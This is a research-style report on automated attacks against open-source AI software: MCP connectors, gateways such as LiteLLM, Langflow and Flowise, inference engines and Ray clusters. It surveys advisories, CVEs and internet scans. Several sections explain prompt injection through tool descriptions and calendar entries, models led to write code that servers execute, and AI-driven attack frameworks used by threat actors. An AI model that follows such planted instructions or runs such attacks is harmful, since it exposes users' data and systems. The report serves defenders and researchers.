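# Automated attacks on open-source AI libraries, connectors and development pipelines

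## AI software, its connectors and the ways attacks are automated

Automated attacks on open-source AI software are attempts to break in, successful or not, in which programs do some or all of the work of finding and exploiting a weakness. The targets are the libraries developers use to build AI applications, the connectors that link a model to outside data and tools, and the build pipelines (CI/CD), which automatically test, package and publish software. Anyone may read, copy and reuse open-source code, so a company's AI assistant usually contains a good deal of software written by people the company does not know. A system's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider can try to get in.

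A language model takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software around the model handles everything else an assistant does, such as looking up an order or sending an email, and needs network access and secret keys.

### One request through a typical deployment

Suppose a retailer runs a support assistant, and a customer types a question about a late parcel. The question goes to the application, the web service the customer sees. The application can identify the customer and has a key that lets it request answers from a model.

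An orchestration framework, such as LangChain, Langflow or Flowise, is software that runs inside the application or next to it and chains model calls, tools and data together. It turns the question into a prompt, adds the retailer's instructions and a list of available tools, and acts on the model's reply. LangChain's *Security policy* notes that its integrations reach local and remote file systems, databases and APIs (the interfaces through which programs call each other), and it advises developers to grant each application only the permissions it needs, for example read-only credentials. That advice matters because a library runs with the application's permissions and can read whatever the application can read, including the keys that developers often keep in environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts). If a flaw in the framework lets an attacker run their own code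 on the machine over a network (remote code execution), the attacker gets those keys too.

The prompt then goes to an AI gateway, which sends requests to several model providers and holds their keys. LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* describes the steps in one widely used open-source gateway. LiteLLM looks for the application's "virtual key" in a cache and, if it isn't there, in a database. It checks the request against the limits for that key, user and team. A router picks an available deployment of the model and tries another if the call fails. The gateway translates the request into the chosen provider's format.

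The real provider keys stay in the gateway's encrypted storage. According to LiteLLM's *What Is an AI Gateway?*, application teams never see them, and an administrator can revoke a leaked virtual key in seconds. The administrator also has a master key that can create virtual keys, according to LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys*. This limits the damage from a careless application, but it also concentrates the risk, because an intruder who controls the gateway can spend from every provider account behind it.

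Ordinary gateway features can also give attackers a way in. When a user's message links to an image and the provider accepts only image data, LiteLLM downloads the image itself. Any server that fetches URLs supplied by untrusted users needs protection against server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes the server send requests to places the attacker cannot reach directly. Attackers often target a cloud platform's metadata service, which can give credentials to machines inside the platform that request them.

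If the retailer buys answers from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the model runs on that company's machines. If it runs an open-weight model itself, it needs its own model server, such as vLLM. vLLM's *Security* guide warns that when several machines share a model, the traffic between them is insecure by default unless the operator isolates the network, because the underlying PyTorch library sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. An API key protects only some of the server's functions, and an outsider who can reach the others may be able to run or interrupt the model without a key. The guide recommends a reverse proxy, a front server that passes on only approved kinds of request. Even if a model server holds no customer database, it processes every prompt and controls expensive processors.

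Model servers and frameworks also load files from elsewhere, which exposes them to unsafe deserialisation. This means loading stored data in a format that can run code while the program reads it. Python's pickle format, for years a common way to store model weights, is the best-known example.

The model still has no information about the parcel. It replies with a request to use a tool, such as an order lookup with the customer's number. The framework passes this request to a connector, a component that lets a model reach an outside tool, service or data store. The connector logs in to the order database with its own credentials and returns the matching rows. These go into the model's next prompt, and the model writes its answer. How much an intruder gains from the connector depends largely on the permissions of that database account. A read-only account limited to one table exposes only that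 table. Developers in a hurry, however, tend to use an administrator's account because they know it will work, and that exposes everything in the database.

### How the Model Context Protocol works

Developers once wrote a separate connector for each pairing of application and service. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications call outside tools through MCP servers. The project that maintains the standard counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

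Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a system made up of a host, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, such as a coding assistant. It creates one client for each server it uses, and each client communicates only with that server. Servers offer tools, data or prompt templates. The system is designed so that the host keeps the full conversation, while each server receives only the part it needs and cannot see the other servers.

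A tool call begins when the client requests a server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. The host shows this list to the model, the model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the client sends the call. The result is then added to the model's context, the text it works from. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says that a person "should" always be able to refuse a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, and much of MCP's security depends on recommendations.

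Whoever writes an MCP server also writes the tool descriptions that the model reads. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a security assessment of internet-facing MCP servers, traces several classes of flaw to this link between natural-language text and code execution. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in what a model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The text can be in a tool's description, or in an email, web page or database row that a legitimate tool returns.

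Servers can label their tools, for instance as read-only or destructive, and a host may use the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. In a post on these labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that an untrusted server can mark a tool read-only and still delete files. For developers who need a guarantee, it recommends network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted environment. The post also discusses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Together, these give an attacker everything needed to steal data. Researchers have demonstrated an attack of this kind that chains a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. A user can therefore create a dangerous session by combining servers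 that would each pass inspection alone.

MCP servers run in two main ways. With the local transport, stdio, the host starts the server as a program on the user's own computer and exchanges messages with it directly. Remote attackers cannot connect to such a server, but it runs with the user's identity and takes its credentials from the environment. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious local server can execute any command the client could. With the remote transport, Streamable HTTP, the server is a web service with its own address that many clients can call.

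A remote server can require callers to prove their identity, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, and its *Streamable HTTP* (2026) only recommends authentication. A developer can therefore comply with the standard and still publish a server that anyone can use. Padilla points out that popular hosting platforms issue public addresses without requiring a login, and that an open server's tool list shows strangers, in machine-readable form, what it can do. According to Padilla, Censys, a company that scans the internet, had found more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints by May 2026.

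Some developers run local servers over HTTP, which combines the risks of running locally and of using HTTP. The standard recommends that these servers accept connections only from their own machine and requires them to check where web requests come from. Without these protections, a website open in the user's browser may be able to reach the server through DNS rebinding, a trick that makes the site's name point to the user's own computer.

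Before the July 2026 specification, a remote client opened a session and repeated a session number with each call (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Now every request carries all the protocol information it needs, so any copy of the server can handle it. A server that must remember something, such as a shopping basket, issues an identifier that the model passes back later. If the server accepts that identifier as proof of identity, anyone who obtains it can act on another person's data. The revision also tightened the checks for servers that use authorisation, but it left authorisation optional.

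### How a package reaches its users

A package is a bundle of code with a name and a version number. Its maintainer keeps the source in a repository, usually on GitHub, where outsiders can propose changes through pull requests. When the maintainer releases a new version, the build pipeline typically starts a fresh machine, copies the source onto it, installs the other packages the project needs and runs the tests. It then uploads the finished package to a public registry, PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The upload requires a credential, either a stored token or a temporary one, and the same machine may hold keys to the project's cloud accounts.

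A user installs a package with one command. The installer fetches the package and everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. Unless the user has fixed the version numbers, it generally takes the newest compatible versions. Some packages run code during installation, before anyone calls their functions. Local MCP servers are distributed the same way. Padilla names npm and Python packaging as the dominant channels, with tools that can download and start a server in one step.

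A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victims through software they install or depend on. The attacker may steal a maintainer's password, slip a change into the pipeline, tamper with a dependency or publish a package whose name is deceptively similar to a legitimate one's. Pipelines are especially attractive targets because they run other people's code on machines that hold valuable keys.

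### Where the weak points are

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* on 11 May 2026. The group judged that frontier models, the most capable ones, remain highly resilient to direct compromise, but that the software around them can be vulnerable, including open-source wrapper libraries, API connectors and skill configuration files. A wrapper library simplifies calls to a model. A skill is an add-on, often a mix of instructions and scripts, that equips an agent for a task.

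The group wrote that, through early 2026, attackers had made no breakthrough against the core security logic of frontier models. They instead used familiar supply-chain tactics, as in the compromise of LiteLLM that March. The group based this judgement on incident investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, activity seen in the Gemini model and its own research. These sources are good evidence of which tactics attackers used, but weaker evidence of how well models resist attack, because Google sells a frontier model and the report includes no measurement of resilience.

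"Direct compromise" is also a narrow phrase, because it doesn't cover an attacker who plants text in a calendar entry and gets an intact model to misuse a connector. The MCP project's post on tool labels says that models cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from those an attacker has embedded in a document.

### How specialists record flaws

When researchers disclose a flaw, it usually receives a CVE, a public identifier for that vulnerability. A separate catalogue, CWE, numbers the types of weakness, so analysts can count all cases of, say, unsafe deserialisation. Many CVE records also include a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10.

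OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, shows why the score should be read carefully. It concerns vLLM deployments that span several machines and rates the flaw 7.5, or "high", because an attacker can exploit it over a network without a login or any help from a user. The title mentions data exposure, but the score assigns no loss of confidentiality and reflects only the threat to availability, meaning the risk that the service stops working. Many serious weaknesses never get a CVE, such as a remote MCP server left open to everyone, because the server is working as its owner configured it.

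An n-day is a flaw attacked after its publication, and a zero-day is one attacked before a fix exists. Time-to-exploit is the interval between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known use in an attack; it is negative if the attack came first. A published advisory prompts owners to update, but it also shows attackers where to look. Much then depends on how fast each side can work, which automation directly affects.

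### Four degrees of automation

Scripted scanning is the simplest level of automation. A program sends the same harmless-looking request to many addresses, identifies which replies come from vulnerable software and sends those systems a ready-made exploit. Padilla notes that the scanning tool ZMap can survey every IPv4 internet address in under an hour. A person writes the exploit once, and the script chooses targets only by checking replies against a pattern.

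A worm is malware that spreads itself, using each victim to reach the next. Like scanners, worms do not need AI. The Morris worm spread across the early internet in 1988. A worm in a package registry steals a publishing credential from a developer's computer or a build pipeline, uses it to release infected versions of that developer's packages, and repeats the theft wherever someone installs them. How far it spreads depends on which packages the stolen credentials allow it to publish.

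With AI-written exploits, a model helps find a flaw or write the code that attacks it, and a person may then launch the attack by conventional means. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a zero-day in a popular open-source administration tool. The exploit bypassed the second step of a two-step login, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Google Threat Intelligence Group had high confidence that a model had supported both the discovery and the exploit. The script contained tutorial-like explanations and an invented severity score. The flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, a type that models find more readily than traditional scanners do. The script's style is decent evidence that a model wrote it, but the evidence that a model also found the flaw is less direct.

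An agentic attack framework gives an AI model tools, passes it the results of each action and lets it choose the next step while the attack is under way. Google's group saw a suspected China-linked actor deploy such frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One framework kept a running memory of the target's attack surface and switched between reconnaissance tools based on its own reasoning. The published account describes how the frameworks were used to search for weaknesses and check them, but reports no completed break-in.

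A useful test of AI's part in an attack is whether the attack would continue if the model became unavailable midway. A scanner carrying an AI-written exploit would continue, while an agent would stop. Real operations mix degrees of AI involvement, since an agent can run an ordinary scanner and a worm can carry code that a model wrote. The victim's logs may look much the same in every case, so evidence of AI's part in attacks mostly comes from different sources than evidence of how often attacks happen.

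| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Code and advisory studies | Which types of flaw exist, and in which packages | Whether anyone attacks them; mistakes in how owners set up their servers |
| Internet scans | How many servers accept strangers, and what they offer | Systems on private networks; often, who owns a server or what it is for |
| Repository studies | How projects review, test and publish code | Whether a loose practice led to a break-in |
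| Incident reports | How one attack worked and what the attacker took | How common such attacks are |
| Honeypots (decoy systems that record attacks) and exploitation records | How soon and how often attackers try a flaw | Attacks that avoid decoys or go unnoticed; usually, whether AI wrote the exploit |
| Laboratory tests | What AI can do under known conditions | How often attackers do it |
| Threat intelligence | What investigators saw particular groups do, including with AI | The total volume; outsiders can rarely check the raw data |
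| Tests of defences | How far a measure stops the attacks in the test | How it fares against attacks that nobody tried |

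## What code and advisory studies find in open-source AI libraries

When someone reports a flaw in an open-source package, the maintainers usually publish a security advisory, a short notice that lists the package, the affected versions and the type of weakness. GitHub keeps a public database of these advisories. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study what goes wrong in software built around language models.

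### The weaknesses in 295 advisories

The researchers searched advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp", and found 295 matching advisories covering 133 packages. Because a keyword search also picks up software that merely mentions AI, they read each package's documentation to sort the packages into groups. Eighty-four packages exist to run or coordinate language models and account for 226 advisories. Another 16, with 34 advisories, are general tools often used in AI systems, such as vector databases. The other 33, with 35 advisories, have little or nothing to do with language models. About two-thirds of all the advisories were rated high or critical, and about a fifth had no fix when the researchers collected the data.

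Code injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as code, appeared 24 times. Command injection, in which the server executes a command containing the attacker's text, and unsafe deserialisation each appeared 22 times. Cross-site scripting, which runs an attacker's script in another user's browser, appeared 19 times, as did a narrower catalogue entry for operating-system command injection. Path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, appeared 18 times. Web developers have dealt with all of these for years. Shifat and colleagues concluded that no LLM-specific implementation weakness had emerged.

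Those counts include the 35 advisories on unrelated packages. The team also drew 100 advisories at random from the other 260 for closer study. Command injection was the most common in this sample, with 11 advisories, followed by operating-system command injection and unsafe deserialisation with nine each and code injection with eight. The same families were still the most common, though in a different order, so the unrelated packages don't explain the result.

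Two of the researchers then labelled each of the 100 advisories using a list of ten risks in language-model applications, published by the security foundation OWASP. Of these, 37 received more than one label. "Supply chain" was the most common with 44, followed by "excessive agency" (a model with more power to act than is safe) with 20 and prompt injection with 18. The supply-chain label includes ordinary flaws in third-party components, so the 44 advisories are not necessarily cases of tampering. The label coincided most often with operating-system command injection and missing login checks.

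### When the model carries the attack

The conclusion that nothing new has emerged depends partly on the catalogue used to reach it. CWE has had an entry for badly constructed prompts since November 2024, according to CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* (2024), so people writing advisories could have used it throughout the study period. The catalogue also has an entry for programs that accept a model's output without checking it, but MITRE's *CWE-1426*, the official page for that weakness, discourages people from using it to label real flaws. The catalogue's example, as CVE Find reproduces it, is a chat program that fails to clean up model output and so allows cross-site scripting. An analyst who follows the guidance will file such a case under cross-site scripting, and the statistics won't show that a model was involved. Shifat and colleagues acknowledge that GitHub's advisories have no field for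 recording a model's involvement.

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 known flaws in 230 open-source AI components listed on huntr, a platform that pays people to find bugs in AI software. Five researchers traced how an attacker would exploit the flaws and found 41 (1.4%) where the attack could not work without a language model.

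Different denominators and criteria explain much of the gap between that result and the 18 prompt-injection cases in a sample of 100. Ma and colleagues judged 2,772 of the flaws they studied unrelated to language models, and 41 of the remaining 116 is about a third. They also left out doubtful cases and required the model to be a necessary step in the attack, while an OWASP label requires only that the risk apply. The share of flaws that involve a model therefore depends heavily on what counts as AI software. It is small across AI components in general but substantial in the code that handles prompts and replies.

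In 20 of the 41 cases, the application ran code or an expression that the model had written. In seven it ran a database query from the model, and in another seven the model chose a tool or filled in its inputs. The remaining seven involved displaying or parsing the model's output. Of the 41 flaws, 65.9% were injection weaknesses and 51.2% were critical.

Langflow, for example, has an assistant that writes new components for users, and the server checks the assistant's code before passing it on. According to the advisory text reproduced in Corgea's *Langflow has Authenticated Code Execution in Agentic Assistant Validation*, this check runs the code. An attacker who can use the assistant can therefore make a request that leads the model to write malicious code, which the server then runs. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN338* (2026) lists the vulnerability as critical and fixed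 in version 1.9.0. Running untrusted text as code is an old programming mistake, but here the model writes the code, so a filter that inspects the attacker's request for code may find only an innocent-looking English sentence.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, found this pattern across several classic web flaws. They argue that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that accepts its output without checking it, rather than creating the weakness itself. To test one of these flaws, server-side request forgery (SSRF), they built a small ticketing application whose model could fetch web addresses, and tried five scenarios with seven models. Susceptibility varied substantially between models, even though the application stayed the same.

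In November 2026 AWS published a record, listed by CIRCL, of a flaw in its Kiro Web coding service. AWS filed it under both operating-system command injection and the newer prompt weakness. Planted content could make the agent repeat text that then ran as commands, but only with particular models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. An owner can therefore make an application more or less exploitable by switching models, without changing its code. Traditional flaws don't behave this way, and the difference makes severity harder to rate.

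Flaws of this kind also seem harder to repair. Developers' fixes for them changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for the other flaws in LLM software that Ma and colleagues examined. One such flaw was in LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to data. It let an attacker get the model to write a query that created files on the server. A repair agent's fix blocked all queries containing suspicious words, including harmless ones. The human developers instead used the database's permission system to forbid the dangerous action.

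Shifat and colleagues are right about the defect a programmer has to find in the code, but their finding is less useful for tracing where the attacker's input comes from. A review that follows only direct user input will miss input that arrives through the model.

### Servers that run code without checking who asks

Langflow lets people build AI workflows by dragging components onto a canvas. Each component contains Python code, which the server runs when it builds the workflow. Because Langflow is designed to run code that users supply, its safety depends on which users the server accepts code from. The security company Expel examined six Langflow flaws and traced them all to the server running code or a workflow without verifying who made the request or what that person was allowed to run.

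The first, CVE-2025-3248, was in a function that checked whether Python code was valid. Anyone who could reach the server could submit code to the function without logging in, and the server ran it. The developers fixed this by requiring a login. Another of the six, CVE-2026-0770, also involved code validation. Resecurity's *Exploiting Langflow's validate_code Endpoint for Remote Code Execution* explains that the server executed the submitted Python, although compiling it would have checked the syntax without running it.

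Requiring a login is not always a possible fix, as CVE-2026-33017 shows. Langflow users can make a workflow public and share the link, which is how many Langflow chatbots reach customers. Those customers have no accounts, so the server has to accept their requests without a login. It should then load the saved workflow from its database. But according to NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, visitors could also send their own workflow definition, which the server used instead of the saved one, running any Python it contained.

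HackerNoon's *CVE-2026-33017* is a first-hand account by the researcher who found the flaw. Langflow let logged-in developers send a workflow definition to test it before saving, and the public route had the same option. The researcher found the flaw by looking at what Langflow had already fixed and searching for the same pattern elsewhere in the code, which attackers can also do with little effort. The researcher recommended removing that option from the public route rather than requiring a login, which would have broken every public chatbot.

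NVD lists version 1.9.0 as the fix, but a June 2026 record for the same route, OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026), lists 1.9.0 and 1.9.1 among the affected versions and gives 1.9.2 as the fix. Like the earlier record, it describes visitors supplying their own Python to a public workflow. The two descriptions don't make clear whether the first repair was incomplete or one of the records has the wrong versions, so owners who stopped updating at 1.9.0 may still have been exposed.

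Requiring a login did not prevent attacks through two of Langflow's other flaws. In CVE-2025-34291, the server accepted requests from any website, so a malicious page open in another browser tab could act as the logged-in user. In CVE-2026-55255, the server checked that a user had logged in but not that the user owned the workflow, so anyone with an account could run another user's workflow if they knew its identifier. Expel says little about the sixth flaw, CVE-2026-9198, except that it allows remote code execution and was fixed in version 1.10.1. Langflow also has an automatic login, which the finder of the public-workflow flaw describes as the default, that gives visitors an administrator's session without a password.

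### Settings and keys that turn into instructions

Flowise, like Langflow, lets users assemble AI applications visually. One of its components connects an application to an outside MCP server, using settings the user types in. These settings are data, such as an address and a few options, so a parser that only reads data can handle them. Flowise 3.0.5 instead ran the text as JavaScript. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025), the official record, this code had the full privileges of the Flowise process and could start other programs and read files. Version 3.0.6 fixed the flaw.

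Expel adds that Flowise's login protection was historically weak by default, so anyone on the network could reach the application unless its owner had turned on authentication. It also lists a second Flowise flaw, CVE-2025-8943, in which settings for an MCP connection reached a command shell. Software that starts local MCP servers has to turn a setting into a command. Unless the developer restricts which commands are possible, anyone who can use the form for adding a connector can use it to run programs.

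SQL injection is the same mistake in a database query. Suppose a program looks up a customer by pasting the name from a web form into a query. If someone enters a name containing SQL syntax, the database reads part of it as instructions, and the query does something the programmer didn't intend. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, which sends the query and the value separately so that the database never interprets the value as SQL.

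In 2026, the AI gateway LiteLLM had a flaw, CVE-2026-42208, that let a caller's input alter the structure of a privileged database operation, according to Expel. Version 1.83.7 fixed it. Expel advises parameterising every query and checking headers before they reach the login logic, so that a crafted token can't bypass it. An attacker doesn't need a valid key to exploit a flaw in the virtual-key lookup, and the same database may hold the company's provider keys. This kind of bug is familiar from ordinary web applications that use a database.

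### Loading a model or a message can run code

A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding a Python object. Some steps name a function and its inputs, and Python calls that function as it reads the file. This makes pickle convenient for saving complicated objects, but also lets whoever writes the file choose what runs on the machine that opens it.

The AI security company HiddenLayer lists its discoveries in its *AI Security Advisory*, including many cases of this kind. In February 2026, for example, it reported that the loader in Flair, a language-processing library, turned off the PyTorch setting that restricts loading to a model's weights. It had reported the same choice in Keras in October 2025. In December 2024, it found that a Bosch tool for scanning models executed the malicious code in the Keras models it was scanning.

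LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics library, can run a robot's model on a separate machine, called a policy server, which receives the robot's data over the network. Expel lists CVE-2026-25874 as remote code execution without a login, caused by the policy server unpickling messages it received. Anyone who could reach the server could run code on it by sending a message, with no need for a model file. Expel advises moving to a version later than 0.5.1. Developers who distrust downloaded models may still overlook this risk, because traffic between two parts of their own system doesn't feel like a download.

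Much of the field has moved from pickle to safetensors for storing weights. A safetensors file holds arrays of numbers with their names and shapes, and has no place for instructions. *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza*, a 2024 report by the software-security company JFrog, lists safetensors among the formats that don't allow code to run on loading. The change removes one type of attack on weight files, but it doesn't protect messages like LeRobot's. JFrog also announced flaws that a crafted model could trigger even in "usually safe" formats.

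A model also comes with files other than its weights. In September 2026 HiddenLayer reported a flaw in MLflow, a widely used tool for tracking and storing models. A model saved in MLflow comes with a settings file that names the Python module needed to load it, and MLflow imported whatever module the file named. An attacker could therefore put code next to the model and name it in the settings file, regardless of the format of the weights.

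ChromaDB had a similar problem. It is a vector database, which stores passages of text along with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so that an application can find passages similar to a question. Each collection of passages has settings that specify which model produces its embeddings. That model can come from Hugging Face, a public site where anyone can upload models, and some models there include their own Python code. If the "trust remote code" option is on, the software that loads the model also runs that code.

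In CVE-2026-45833, which HiddenLayer published in June 2026, a logged-in user with permission to update a collection could change its settings to name a malicious model and switch that option on. ChromaDB then fetched the model and ran its code on the database server. HiddenLayer published several access-control flaws in ChromaDB on the same day. ChromaDB's only built-in system for assigning roles checked whether a user held a permission but not which customer's data the permission covered, so someone with write access to one customer's collections could change everyone's. The login requirement therefore gives less protection in a service that many companies share, because every customer has a login.

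The option is reasonable for a researcher who has read the code and wants to run it. It becomes a problem when a database server lets remote users change it like any other setting.

### Insecure code copied between inference engines

Researchers have found unsafe message handling like LeRobot's in several inference engines, the software inside model servers such as vLLM. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* explains how it got there. In 2024 the company's researchers examined Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building on its Llama models. The software used ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs, and called a convenience function that receives and unpickles a message in one step. The connection required no login, so anyone who could reach it could run code.

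Oligo then found nearly identical code in engines from NVIDIA, Modular and others. Developers had copied whole files from one project to another with few changes. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a popular engine, was adapted from vLLM, according to a comment at the top of the file. Modular borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang for its engine.

| Project | CVE | Response, according to Oligo Security |
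|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024: replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025: made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025: added a cryptographic check on messages |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025: replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes |
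| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | No fix |

The last column describes the situation in November 2025, when Oligo published its report. The comment in SGLang's file is strong evidence that its code was copied. For some of the other engines, the evidence is only that the code is similar, and two programmers who use the same convenient function will write similar code without copying. Oligo also suggests that AI coding tools repeat the pattern because it is common in existing code. This is plausible, but Oligo doesn't measure it.

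Flaws in copied code are harder to track, however the copying happened. Automated tools match package names and versions, so they can warn the owners of a project that depends on vLLM as a package, but not those of a project that contains a file pasted from vLLM. In the second case, somebody has to notice the resemblance and report the flaw again. SGLang and Sarathi-Serve had no CVE for their copies of the flaw, so a scanner that relies on CVEs would have reported nothing. Severity ratings were little help even for the original flaw, in Llama Stack, for which The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives two scores, 6.3 and 9.3.

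### What advisory counts leave out

Advisories document flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. Expel tracks more than 1,250 CVEs in AI products and reports evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of them. That figure is rough because Expel counts published demonstration code and statistical forecasts as evidence, along with reports of real attacks. Its table also lists exactly three exploited flaws for nine of the ten products it examined, and three is the number it goes on to profile, so the count may partly reflect where the analysts stopped. Even so, it seems safe to say that most published flaws in AI software have no known attack behind them.

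Comparing products by their number of advisories is riskier still. Expel's table lists 161 CVEs for the automation tool n8n, 121 for Langflow and 30 for Ollama, which runs models on a user's own computer. Expel notes that Ollama requires no login by default, but a default setting doesn't add to the CVE count. JFrog reported 15 critical CVEs in MLflow over two years, against two in Jenkins, a long-established build server, and blamed the immaturity of machine-learning software. That is probably part of the explanation, but JFrog's team had just spent months looking for bugs in such projects and found 22 across 15 projects, and huntr pays others to do the same. A project under that much scrutiny will collect advisories faster than an equally weak one that nobody examines.

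The number of flaws found depends as much on the choice of tool as on the amount of attention the software gets. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that maps how an agent's components connect, looks for paths from outside input to a dangerous operation, and then tries each path on the running agent. It found 11 flaws in Langflow. An earlier testing tool found three, and a tool that analyzes code without running it found none that the researchers could confirm. The researchers were comparing their own system with its rivals, so the results may overstate its advantage.

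In five popular coding agents, including Aider and Cline, the system triggered 44 flaws, 12 of which had CVE numbers by publication. A study of CVEs would miss the other 32. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) describes another automated tester, which found 365 flaws in 19 of 20 agent applications. That is more than all the advisories Shifat and colleagues gathered across 133 packages, although flaws and advisories are not quite equivalent. About 83% of the 365 flaws required the agent to use several tools in sequence, so checking each tool alone can miss them.

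Some flaws never receive a CVE, even after they are fixed. JFrog found that a user of ZenML's cloud service could become an administrator of someone else's server. ZenML fixed the flaw promptly, but it received no CVE because it was in a hosted service. Langflow's public-workflow flaw nearly went unrecorded too. The developers, who were new to the advisory process, merged a fix on 10 March 2026 and closed the advisory without publishing it. The researcher who had reported the flaw explained that users would get no automatic alert without a CVE, and the developers reopened the advisory and published it on 16 March.

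## What internet scans find about exposed servers and connectors

A server can be exposed even when its software works as the developers intended, because the owner has left the login off or opened the machine to the whole internet. Updating repairs a code flaw, which is present in every copy of the affected version, but it usually doesn't fix a poor configuration on an individual server. Poor configurations also seldom have advisories that researchers can count, so researchers have to find these servers by connecting from outside, as attackers do.

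### Ray's missing login

Ray is an open-source framework that runs Python programs across a cluster, a group of machines working together. Companies use it to train and run AI models too large for one machine. A developer submits a job through a web interface, and Ray runs it. The job can be any program, including system commands. Before version 2.52.0, Ray had no way to check who had submitted a job.

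The security company Bishop Fox reported in 2023 that Ray lacked authentication for a critical function, which could give an outsider control of every machine in the cluster. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed four other flaws that researchers reported at about the same time. It did not fix the missing authentication, writing in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that "it is not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug".

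Anyscale argued that Ray is designed to run code for anyone allowed to use a cluster, so strangers should be blocked at the network around the cluster. It feared that a login inside Ray might even do harm if owners relied on it and neglected the network. The company accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add a login later as a second layer of protection.

This works only if owners know they have to isolate the cluster. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, published in March 2024, gives reasons to doubt that owners knew this. Industry experts Oligo consulted didn't know that Ray's dashboard accepted jobs. Deployment templates made the dashboard listen on every network interface, and Ray's own guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines, encouraged people to expose it.

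The dispute also affected the warnings owners received. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* still labels the record "disputed", which means the CVE programme takes no side. According to Oligo, many scanning tools skipped disputed records and the OSV database didn't list the flaw at the time, so a company could have checked all its software without getting a warning about Ray.

### Attacks on exposed clusters

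Oligo found hundreds of clusters that attackers had already entered. Most contained cryptocurrency-mining software or a reverse shell, a connection that gives an attacker a command line on the machine. The job history showed that attackers had read files of hashed passwords. The machines also held database credentials, SSH keys and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack. For most of these, Oligo's evidence shows only that an attacker could have taken them.

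The start date is uncertain too. The first mining program Oligo noticed dated from 21 February 2024. Oligo put the start of the campaign months earlier because an address the attackers used had accepted connections since September 2023, but the attackers might have been using it for something else.

Anyscale responded by calling the clusters "misconfigured" and releasing a tool that checks whether outsiders can reach a cluster's ports. It warned that a clean result did not guarantee that outsiders couldn't reach the cluster, and that an open port might still require a login. A spokesperson told TechTarget that, to the company's knowledge, no Anyscale customer had reported related malicious activity. Anyscale's hosted service already required a login, so the lack of customer reports is weak evidence about people who run the free software themselves.

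*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, by different attackers, which Oligo identified in early November 2025. The attackers submitted small test jobs to servers across the internet. The jobs made servers contact an address the attackers were watching, which showed them which servers were vulnerable. The attackers then used Ray's normal scheduling to start their malware on every machine in a cluster. They limited the malware to about 60% of the processors to avoid attention, and infected machines fetched updates every 15 minutes.

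None of this required a code flaw, and blocking the attackers' accounts barely slowed them down. On 5 November, GitLab removed the account that distributed the malware. By 10 November the attackers had a repository on GitHub, and when that disappeared on 17 November, they opened another the same day. The abstract of a talk that OWASP (2026) scheduled for June described the campaign as still active.

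Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote parts of the malware, because it contained explanatory comments and pointless status messages. Google's threat group used similar stylistic evidence for the administration tool. The evidence from the malware concerns who wrote the scripts, and the search for victims looks like ordinary automated scanning.

### Why counts of exposed Ray servers disagree

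Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 affected hosts worldwide on 28 March 2024, while Oligo wrote of thousands that same month. Lumelsky and Elbaz report more than 230,000 exposed servers in November 2025, based on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. They say that some are honeypots and that they had confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. They describe the growth as tenfold but also as a rise from a few thousand, which would be far more than tenfold. The abstract of the OWASP talk repeats the 230,000 figure, so the talk probably doesn't provide a new count.

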